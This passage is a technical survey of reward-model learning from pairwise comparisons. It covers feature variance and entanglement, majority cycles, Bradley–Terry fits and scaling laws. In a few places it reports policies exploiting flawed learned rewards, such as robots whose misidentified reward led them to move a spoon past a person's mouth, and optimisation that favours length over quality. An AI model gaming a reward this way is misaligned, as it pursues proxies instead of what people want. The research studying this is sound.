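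Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked out how strong this effect is. Kernel regression fits a penalised linear function on a set of features, possibly an infinite one, that a measure of similarity between inputs defines. The method first finds uncorrelated directions in the feature space, each with a variance η. After P examples, the average fitted function contains this fraction of the true function's component along a direction:

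Pη / (Pη + κ).

The effective penalty κ is the penalty the user sets plus an extra amount due to the directions not yet learned. With κ held at 1, a hundred examples recover 99% of the component along a direction with variance 1, half if the variance is 0.01, and 1% if it is 0.0001. High-variance directions are learned first, and those with low variance η remain mostly unlearned until the number of examples P is around κ/η.

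The sum of these fractions over all directions is a standard measure of effective dimension. For 4,096 features whose variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, again with κ at 1, the effective dimension is about 15 with 100 examples, 49 with 1,000 and 154 with 10,000. Most of the 4,096 weights therefore stay close to zero, and a longer feature vector doesn't necessarily require more data, as long as the extra directions vary little.

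This sum counts the directions a learner can use, whether or not people care about them. To predict how fast a learner picks up a particular task, Canatar and colleagues also measured how much of the target lies in the top directions. They compared two tasks on images of handwritten digits, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The variances were almost the same, but more of the 0-versus-1 distinction lay in the top directions, and the error on that task fell faster. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones.

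A direction with zero variance is never learned, which is equivalent to the features omitting it. Canatar and colleagues found that in regression, the missing part of the target acts like label noise. They also found that if the penalty is too weak, total error can rise for a while as data are added, which is worse than a constant error floor. Their formulas are for numerical targets and squared loss. The bias toward high-variance directions should carry over to penalised Bradley–Terry training, which has the same kind of penalty, but the exact fractions won't.

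### Why an important feature may vary little

A feature's variance doesn't necessarily reflect how useful it is or how well the network computes it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent properties of a string of bits: an easy one, the value of a single bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks got both right on all new inputs, yet the easy property accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the highest variance, the easy property could still be read perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions.

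They then trained new classifiers on these representations, using labels that the two properties predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two about equally when both predicted the labels weakly, and increasingly on the easy one as both predicted them more strongly.

If something similar happens in language models, a reward model will tend to learn the tone or format of an answer before its logical validity, even if the base model represents validity accurately. The bias isn't universal, as one type of image network favoured shape over colour even though colour was easier to learn. Properties that were more common in training or learned earlier also took up more variance. These results come from small networks trained on artificial tasks, so they show that useful information can be buried, but not how often this happens in a large language model.

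### Entanglement

Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.9 across the compared pairs. The variance of each estimated weight is then about 5.3 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3), so estimating their separate effects with the same precision takes about 5.3 times as many comparisons.

We can see why by replacing the two features with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. These new features are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. It takes few comparisons to learn that people like answers that are both long and good, but many more to learn how they judge long, bad answers or short, good ones. So when two features are entangled, the buried feature is their difference. At a correlation of 1, that difference has no variance, and, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, no amount of data can separate the two effects.

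Entanglement can also come from who writes the prompts. In another of their examples, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers because of their training. If nobody records who is an expert, jargon will seem to improve answers to specialised questions whoever asks them, and a layperson who asks one will get an answer written for experts.

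### Good test accuracy with the wrong weights

Suppose people care only about quality, so the true weights on quality and length are (1, 0). The table shows how often each of three heads ranks a pair correctly, assuming the differences follow a bell curve and the labels contain no noise.

| Weights on quality and length | Correlation 0.9, as in training | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
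| (1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| (0, 1) | 86% | 50% | 33% |

A reward model that measures only length scores 86% on held-out pairs. Label noise makes the heads even harder to tell apart. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, the three heads would score 75%, 71% and 68%.

The bound from Zhu and colleagues has the same limitation, because it limits error only on pairs like those in the training data. For the head with weights (0.5, 0.5), the average squared error in the score difference is 0.05 on the training pairs. The same weights give an error of 0.5 on outputs where quality and length are uncorrelated, and 0.75 where their correlation is −0.5. Optimising a policy tends to cause this kind of distribution shift, because adding words is easier than improving an answer and this head rewards both equally.

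In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed the whole sequence in simulated robots. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, and the input included everything needed to work out the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
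|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so moving closer also meant moving backwards. The reward model learned to favour moving backwards, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward scored the bad policies above the good ones, so poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures. When Tien and colleagues removed inputs that didn't affect the true reward in the reaching task, such as joint angles, performance improved sharply but test accuracy rose only slightly.

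The labels in these experiments came from a formula and the reward networks had no pretraining, so the success rates can't be transferred to language models.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar report a milder test on language-model features. They measure connectivity as the ratio of variation in the training pairs to variation in the outputs to be scored, taken in the direction where this ratio is smallest. With a linear head, both burial and entanglement lower it. They trained heads on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, and tested every head on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback. The head trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2%. Training on SHP gave 78.4%, and training on two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave 74.0% and 74.8%.

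The features and the number of comparisons were the same throughout, so the gap of up to eight points comes from the comparisons. Connectivity explains part of the gap. It was at least 4.5 times higher for SHP than for either safety dataset, but it was also higher for SHP than for UltraFeedback, so it can't be the only factor. The datasets also differ in what their annotators valued, and another reward model, not people, labelled the test pairs.

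### Changing the pairs or the features

Fine-tuning can help when features omit or bury a preference, because it can build a missing combination of features or enlarge one that varies too little. It helps much less when the preference is tied to something else. If long answers are nearly always the better ones in the data, the labels are as ambiguous for a fine-tuned model as for a linear head, and the model will probably rely on whichever feature is easier to use.

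A small number of different pairs can resolve the ambiguity. If quality and length are unrelated in one tenth of the pairs, the overall correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the factor of 5.3 drops to 2.9. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to make such pairs. A language model lists the qualities that ought to matter for a prompt, then rewrites answers to change one quality while keeping the rest fixed. Other added pairs differ only in things that should not matter and are labeled "tie". Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on safety and reasoning.

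Common ways of collecting data can work against this. Developers often sample N outputs and pair the best with one of the others. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, a larger N makes the preferred output more clearly better, which helps when labels are scarce. But it also concentrates comparisons near the top, leaving few between middling outputs. When labels are plentiful, a smaller N is often better.

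Another approach is to separate the features during training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the representation into factors that cause the preference and factors that merely accompany it, such as length or style, and filters out the second group before computing the score. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that the causal factors can be recovered from data, even without measuring a proxy for the irrelevant ones. The proof assumes a model of how the text and labels are generated. Some such assumption is necessary because when two features always move together, the labels are equally consistent with either one causing the preference. Someone also has to decide which features are irrelevant, and that can depend on the prompt. For example, length is irrelevant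 in a mathematics answer but matters when someone asks for a detailed guide.

### What next-word prediction guarantees

None of this shows which preferences a pretrained model's features are likely to contain. The result of Saunshi and colleagues on sentence completion gives a partial answer. For a text s, let p(s) be the list of true probabilities of every possible next word. They call a classification task natural if a linear function of p(s), with no weight larger than B, solves it with a loss of at most τ. If a language model's prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, a linear head on its predicted probabilities has a loss of at most

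τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The term τ is the floor on the error, set by whatever part of the task next-word probabilities omit. B is large when the words that indicate the answer are rare. If "good", "bad" and their synonyms make up a tenth of the probability after a text, the weights have to be around 10 to move the score by 1. Appending a phrase such as "This movie is" helps because it makes those words likely. The number γ is 1 if the task's texts are distributed like the pretraining data, and about 0.001 if they make up a thousandth of it. The proof has to cover the case where all of the model's errors fall on that small part.

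With B = 10, ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the second term is 0.45, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing. With γ = 0.001 it is 14, which guarantees nothing. So the theorem shows what makes a task easy, but we can't use it to predict how accurate a given reward model will be.

Experiments with a small GPT-2 model support this idea. On a dataset of movie reviews, a linear classifier using the model's 768 features identified the sentiment with 87.5% accuracy. A classifier using only the probabilities of 30 or fewer chosen words reached 82.6%. Adding the phrase raised these figures to 89.4% and 85.4%. A random compression of all the word probabilities into 768 numbers gave only 67.5% without the phrase. Most of the sentiment information in the features could therefore be recovered from the probabilities of a few words.

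Reward models compute their scores from a language model's ordinary features. The bound extends to these features under the added assumption that they are linearly related to an average of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual words. This holds only approximately in GPT-2, where the best linear fit left between 18% and 39% of the variation unexplained. The ordinary features still worked better than the averages, and Saunshi and colleagues say their theory doesn't fully explain why.

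### Which preferences fit

Rudeness, formality, relevance and widely shared standards of quality fit the sentence-completion form well, but a company's rule limiting answers to three bullet points fits badly because hardly anyone has written about it.

Mistakes that most readers would miss are more worrying. The probabilities in p(s) describe what people tend to write next. If a proof contains a subtle error and people usually approve of similar proofs, even a perfect language model will assign too high a probability to "correct" after "This proof is". The features may still encode the error, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that a linear head can detect it.

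Including some of a person's earlier choices in the prompt can give the model information about a private taste. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to adapt to such context through ordinary pretraining, and that how well they adapt to a task depends mathematically on the mix of tasks in their training data. A taste that many writers have displayed consistently should therefore be easier to infer than an idiosyncratic one.

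### Newer theory

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, extends this line of work by separating the part of a linear head's error that more labels can remove from the part they can't. For n labelled examples, the excess error is at most a constant times

(a/n + prediction error + linearisation error + mismatch)^((β+1)/(β+2)).

Only a/n shrinks as people supply more labels. The other three terms form the floor: how far the language model is from perfect prediction, how badly a linear function approximates the evidence in its features, and how far the evidence from likely next words departs from the true labels. The subtle error in the proof would count as mismatch. The exponent lies between ½ and 1 and depends on β, which measures how rarely two labels are almost equally likely. Without the floor, the error would fall at least as fast as 1/√n.

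Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to reward models. It assumes that the features vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction, which excludes severely buried preferences, and that the labelled texts follow the same distribution as the pretraining texts, which excludes distribution shift. The theorem is also about classifying words in context, not comparing whole outputs.

Wang also proves that words appearing in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, but the guarantee weakens for rare words. Its error term is √(ε/p), where ε is the prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer of the two words. This term bounds a distance that can't exceed 1, so for a word that makes up one in 100,000 tokens, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 0.00001. Words that draw fine distinctions, such as "patronising" as opposed to "tactful", are much rarer than "good"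 and "bad".

These results may underestimate what pretrained features contain, because they cover only prediction of the immediate next word. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines why transformers also learn features that don't help predict that word. Later positions use the representations at earlier ones, so the loss on later words also shapes what the network computes at earlier positions. For example, an error in a proof often affects the text that follows, when a step fails or someone posts a correction. Training on such text can therefore favor representing the error early. However, this mechanism doesn't determine how much variance the feature gets or whether a linear head can read it.

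## What one reward can recover when people disagree

A reward model with perfect features can still fit its comparisons badly, because the comparisons usually come from many people and the model gives each output only one score.

### How pooled choices form a cycle

Suppose three people rank three answers to the same prompt. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) uses this example to introduce the Condorcet paradox. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

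The problem remains even if people choose with some randomness. If each person's first, second and third choices have scores of 2, 0 and −2, and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pooled probability of preferring A to B is (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.02)/3, or about 0.59. The probability is the same for B over C and for C over A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of different ones.

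A single score can also fail when the majorities form no cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal r(A) − r(B), so the log-odds around any loop of outputs must add up to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that this condition is also sufficient for such scores to exist when the compared pairs link all the outputs. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but scores that fit the first two figures predict that 69% will prefer A to C.

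### Splitting the excess loss in two

How much this costs depends partly on the features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive an exact formula. Let p be the pooled probability that people prefer one output to another. Let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the features can't tell apart. For any head on those features, linear or not,

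excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(score difference)).

KL(p ‖ q) is the extra logistic loss from predicting q when the true probability is p. The split is exact because a head must make the same prediction for every pair in a group of indistinguishable pairs, so its best prediction is the group's average.

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the distinctions that the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the averaged preferences are from anything a single score can produce. Richer features divide the pairs into smaller groups, which can only lower the embedding loss. But smaller groups can also reveal cycles that the averages had hidden, which raises the agreement cost. If the features are the same for every output, p̃ is ½ everywhere. Equal scores fit that perfectly, so all the excess loss is embedding loss.

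Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three outputs described by two binary features, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each output beats the next with probability 2/3, and the third beats the first with the same probability. The log-odds are log 2 for each pair, so they sum to 3 log 2 (about 2.08) around the cycle instead of zero.

With only the first feature, the head can't tell outputs 1 and 3 apart. Output 2 loses to one of them two thirds of the time and beats the other two thirds of the time, so its average win rate against the two is ½. With both features, the head can tell all three outputs apart, but giving them equal scores is still the best it can do. Dong and colleagues include the third of random draws that pair an output with itself, and the losses below do too.

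| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total excess loss | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.012 |

The second feature turns an omission into a visible disagreement and leaves the total unchanged.

The last column comes from their main theorem, which bounds the excess loss from below:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P.

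Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. For a chosen margin δ, P is the probability that three outputs drawn at random form a cycle in which every majority is at least ½ + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided pair. The number ℓ is the log-odds corresponding to ½ + δ. The cycle term follows from the loop condition. The score differences cancel around a loop, so if the log-odds don't cancel, the model must be wrong about at least one pair. The theorem assumes that the model's predictions are no more extreme than p̃ or 1 − p̃.

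### Whether richer features can make the fit worse

Adding features lowers e but raises the guaranteed minimum for P. Dong and colleagues conclude that the smallest and largest representations can both be suboptimal.

This doesn't follow for the lowest attainable loss. If the richer features include everything in the coarser ones, a head can ignore the additions and give the same scores as before, so the lowest attainable loss can't rise. Comparing lower bounds can also mislead, since the bound in the table falls by two thirds while the loss stays the same.

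Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic preferences and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). They grouped items that had the same features at a given dimension and gave each group one score. As the dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension and rose at higher ones.

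In the synthetic runs, each set of features contained the previous one, so the minimum must come from how the researchers fitted the scores or estimated the losses. They fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped too early when there were many groups. Practical training also stops early, so the minimum could still matter, but it isn't a limit set by the features. The researchers also tested direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so nothing was refitted as the dimension changed.

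The real-data tests used sentence encoders much smaller than the language models behind most reward models. They also measured fit to the pooled preferences of a whole dataset, so they don't show how many comparisons a learner needs.

Dong and colleagues also simulated ten rounds of refitting the reward and then shifting the outputs towards those that scored well. Total loss grew. They prove that this procedure is not guaranteed to reduce either part of the loss, and that it can converge only where all remaining outputs have the same score.

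### How often cycles occur

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, in one standard model of random rankings with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But a single cycle among thousands of responses is enough for this result to hold, and it might add almost nothing to the average loss.

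Cycles are rare in elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) finds no robust evidence of one in 253 electoral polls from 59 countries. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 99.63% of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a candidate who would beat every other head to head, but only 73.62% of 22,309 online polls did. Elections usually have few candidates, and people's opinions of them are often related, so the online polls may better match the variety of questions people ask a chatbot.

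Xing measured the misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The difference was large enough to reject the hypothesis that a single score per model explains the votes (p = 0.008). But the best scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and perhaps 0.0013 after a correction for noise. In the three-output example, the loss is about 0.08 bits per comparison of two different outputs. Xing's analysis ranks whole models, however, and averaging over prompts could hide stronger cycles among the answers to a single prompt.

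### What the Bradley–Terry fit finds instead

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that even when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false, training converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, measured by average KL over the pairs that people compared. In a simulation, the researchers altered a set of preferences so that no score could fit them exactly but the closest score stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to this best fit in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data would remove most of the first error but only part of the second.

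According to the same paper, a single score fits exactly if the preferred and rejected outputs are drawn independently of each other, given the prompt. Making one output by editing the other breaks this condition, so a single score may not fit such pairs.

The closest model can rank one output above another that most people prefer to it. If every pair is compared equally often and each output has its own score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by their average win rate, a rule known as the Borda count. In an example from Xing, about 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. A beats both of the others, but B has the higher average win rate (64% against 60%), so the fit puts B first. This can happen even when people agree, since Xing's example assumes that everyone would rank A above B above C on reflection, but that the difference between B and C is easier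 to notice.

An output's win rate also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of people disagree about two responses. Raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the learned order of the other two, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

### Margin, connectivity and the number of comparisons

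Disagreement also increases the number of comparisons needed because it shrinks margins, the differences between the scores that the model has to learn. If 60% of people are certain that A is better and 40% are certain of the opposite, the pooled margin is only 0.41. A lower bound in Xing's paper implies that identifying the majority side with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 20 comparisons of that pair, or about 500 if the split is 52–48. A reward model can learn the majority side from fewer comparisons of that pair by also using related pairs, but only if its features connect them.

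*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* tests margin separately from connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter at test time. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, made small datasets much more informative. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and sometimes poor even when it was high. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

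Margin also helps explain the earlier result on frozen Llama features, where training on SHP gave lower accuracy than training on UltraFeedback even though SHP had higher connectivity. The average learned margin was 8.8 for SHP and 11.3 for UltraFeedback.

In the best-of-N data described earlier, a larger N increases margins but can reduce connectivity. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* analyses this tradeoff when the rejected output is a separate random sample. If one output is better than 90% of samples and another is better than 50%, then with N = 2 the data favour the first by odds of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. With N = 16, the odds are 1.8 to the power of 15, or nearly 7,000 to 1. Margins therefore grow in proportion to N, while connectivity can shrink exponentially.

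In a test with a linear head on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 outputs generated for each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with N = 2. The larger N needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many outputs. In simulations with plentiful labels, N = 2 overtook N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points, but the researchers saw no such reversal on real prompts.

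They also changed which outputs could be sampled. The margin between two outputs grows with the share of samples whose quality lies between theirs. On safety comparisons, adding more low-scoring outputs improved accuracy, and adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

A single reward model picked every winner in the tests on real prompts, so there was no disagreement. When people disagree, the sampling method can change the preferences that appear in the data. Suppose the three people from the start of this section each see all three answers. Pairing each person's favourite with a random other answer splits every pair 50–50, and the cycle disappears from the data. Pairing each favourite with that person's least favourite leaves only A over C, C over B and B over A, which is a unanimous cycle in the opposite direction to the majorities.

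### Modelling people separately

Three separate reward models would fit these three people with no agreement cost. In that sense, a single reward model omits another feature, the identity of the person choosing, which no representation of the prompt and output can supply. *MiCRo* (2025) uses a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, one for each subpopulation, with weights that depend on the prompt. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) recovers separate consistent orderings from choices that form cycles when pooled, although the choices came from language models, not people.

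This reply is strong when the data include who made each choice, but anonymous comparisons are often not enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed group can't identify the types of people in it, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For instance, a 2/3 majority could come from three people with fixed but different rankings, or from identical people who each choose that way two thirds of the time.

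Asking the same person twice can separate these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that lasting disagreement is proportional to the gap between how often different people disagree and how often one person contradicts an earlier answer. With a 2/3 majority, two different people disagree 44% of the time in both cases. People with fixed rankings never contradict themselves, but the identical, random choosers do so 44% of the time. Few datasets let researchers measure even how often different people disagree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that no two people judged the same item in PRISM, a preference dataset, and that HelpSteer2 was released without annotator identities.

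Even with separate models, a shared assistant still needs a way to choose responses when it can't tell who is asking. Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average of people's rewards. The average gives each response a single score, so its ranking can't contain a cycle, but that ranking can differ from the pooled fit's. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the higher average reward (1.33 against 1.0), but medium ones win about 50.3% of comparisons with either, so the pooled fit ranks them first. Bradley–Terry scores also reflect how consistently people choose, so the average is biased towards the preferences of more decisive people.

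Separate reward models for each person take more compute and storage, and they can't remove cycles within one person's choices, such as those caused by uneven attention. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) handles cycles by adding a cyclic component to the usual score. Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu and colleagues analyse, instead predicts the preference for each pair directly and trains a policy whose outputs are preferred at least half the time over any other policy's. Both methods can represent a cycle, but neither reduces an output's quality to one number, so best-of-N selection needs another rule for choosing an output.

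## How reward-model accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

For a fixed set of features, the bounds imply that excess loss falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Each doubling of n halves the excess loss, so most of the improvement comes early. Measured accuracy usually climbs more slowly and for longer. In the best-known experiments, each doubling of the data adds roughly one or two percentage points.

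### Early learning curves

The most detailed early formula comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In their helpfulness data, people chatted with an assistant and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Accuracy on held-out choices roughly followed

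accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm next to the formula, but its appendix elsewhere puts log 64 at about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. On that reading, ten times as many comparisons add 0.015 × 2.303, or 3.5 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters add 1.6. With base-10 logarithms the gains would be only 1.5 and 0.7 points.

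These gains are small. At five minutes a label, going from 80,000 comparisons to 800,000 would take one person about 29 years of full-time work, and would raise accuracy by 3.5 points if the fit still held at that scale. Going from the smallest model to the largest, a 4,000-fold increase in size, adds 5.8 points, about the same as using 48 times as much data.

The formula describes only the middle of the curve. It gives a 100-billion-parameter model 55% accuracy after a single comparison and, with enough comparisons, an accuracy above 100%. D also excludes the comparisons that Bai and colleagues gathered automatically from websites and used in an earlier training stage. They measured the effect of dataset size from a single pass through the data at a fixed learning rate, which may not be the best way to train on a small dataset.

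The fit failed when the same team trained models on a different kind of preference, comparisons of summaries. The curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula described them. The team suggests this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

Those comparisons came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 of them. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) measured the same two slopes for answers written using a web browser.

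| Study | What people compared | Gain from doubling the comparisons | Gain from doubling the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Replies in a conversation | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Nakano and colleagues | Answers with web sources | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |

The gains from data differ by at most a factor of two, but the gains from model size differ by more than a factor of four. The figure for summaries may be high partly because it averages over the jump that Bai and colleagues saw.

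Stiennon and colleagues also tested where larger models did better. They asked people to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether reward models preferred the edited version. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 79.4% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8%, and a separate group of people 84.1%. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the smaller model preferred the original 92.9% of the time and the larger one 97.2%. So the larger model was better at detecting small changes in wording that alter a text's meaning.

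On news summaries, which neither model had trained on, the larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the model's overall accuracy appears to be near the ceiling. But when an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A reward model can therefore be almost as accurate as a person overall and still be clearly biased towards longer summaries, and more comparisons of the same kind may do little to remove that bias.

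### Reward after optimisation

A newer scaling law describes how much a policy improves when it is optimised against the reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models on these labels, starting from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and scored the selected responses with the 70-billion-parameter model. For each number of comparisons M, they recorded the highest average score at any N.

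This peak rose linearly with √(log M). For the smallest model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

Their theory explains the shape without mentioning features. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. Suppose that a fraction p of these are relevant to a new prompt, and that the quality of each output is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The labels say nothing about any other output, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws. The best of many draws from a bell curve is only slightly better than the best of a few, and this limits the average gain to

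σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts this ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, a 37% increase for 500 times as much data. If the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is capped at K, a second limit of σ√(2K) applies. The lower of the two limits applies, so K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-N selection, N can therefore grow at most roughly in proportion to M before the policy starts exploiting the reward model's errors.

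The experiments distinguish these logarithmic curves from much steeper ones, but hardly from each other. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, √(log M) had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger models.

Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their datasets ranged from two prompts to a thousand, so the curve reflects the variety of prompts as well as the number of labels. One model produced both the labels and the final scores, which makes the preferences more consistent than those of a group of people.

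### What a fixed number of features would predict

A standard result in statistics gives the average excess log loss of a model trained on n comparisons. It is about k/(2n) if the model has k adjustable weights and can express the true preferences exactly, training finds the best fit without a regularization penalty, and n is much larger than k. None of these papers applies this formula to its learning curves, so the estimates that follow are rough calculations, not published results.

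With 10,000 comparisons, the excess loss is about 0.2 for k = 4,096 and 0.0025 for k = 50. Suppose the true score differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. A perfect model would predict 73% of labels correctly and have a loss of about 0.53, compared with 0.69 for guessing. An excess of 0.2 would raise the loss to 0.73, which is worse than guessing, and the true figure would be even higher because n is only about 2.4 times k. An excess of 0.0025 would lower accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Reward models do learn from 10,000 comparisons, so they can't be fitting 4,096 equally important weights without constraints.

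The shape of the curve is more informative than any single point. The table shows the accuracy gained with each doubling of the number of comparisons, over the range Stiennon and colleagues tested.

| Assumption | 8,000 to 16,000 | 16,000 to 32,000 | 32,000 to 64,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 50 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| k = 1,200 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| k = 4,096 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
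| Long tail: an 8-point gap that shrinks as n^(−1/4) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Reported average for summaries | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

With 50 features, learning would be almost complete before the experiment began. About 1,200 features would give the right total gain, but the gains would shrink by nearly half with each doubling of the number of comparisons. A long tail of features with decreasing variance comes closer to producing a steady gain. In the analysis by Canatar and colleagues, a penalised learner learns a direction only when n is large enough given that direction's variance. If each successive group of lower-variance directions contains part of the preference, every doubling lets the learner learn another group.

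In the fit by Bai and colleagues, accuracy rises by 3.5 points for every tenfold increase in data, wherever the increase starts. A fixed-k model needs about 120 features to produce that gain between 800 and 8,000 comparisons, and about 1,200 to produce it between 8,000 and 80,000. The apparent number of features grows in proportion to the data, which is further evidence of a long tail rather than a fixed set.

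Other curves resemble those for a small k. When Kaufmann and colleagues went from 580 comparisons to ten times as many, accuracy on similar held-out pairs rose by only 2.4 points, about what 50 features would give. The launch-pad preference in the video game, which took around 100 comparisons, probably needed fewer features. But in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, the score on RewardBench 2 was still rising steeply at the largest dataset. A few dozen features may be enough to predict typical choices between typical outputs, while choices between harder or less familiar outputs depend on features that rarely matter in the training pairs.

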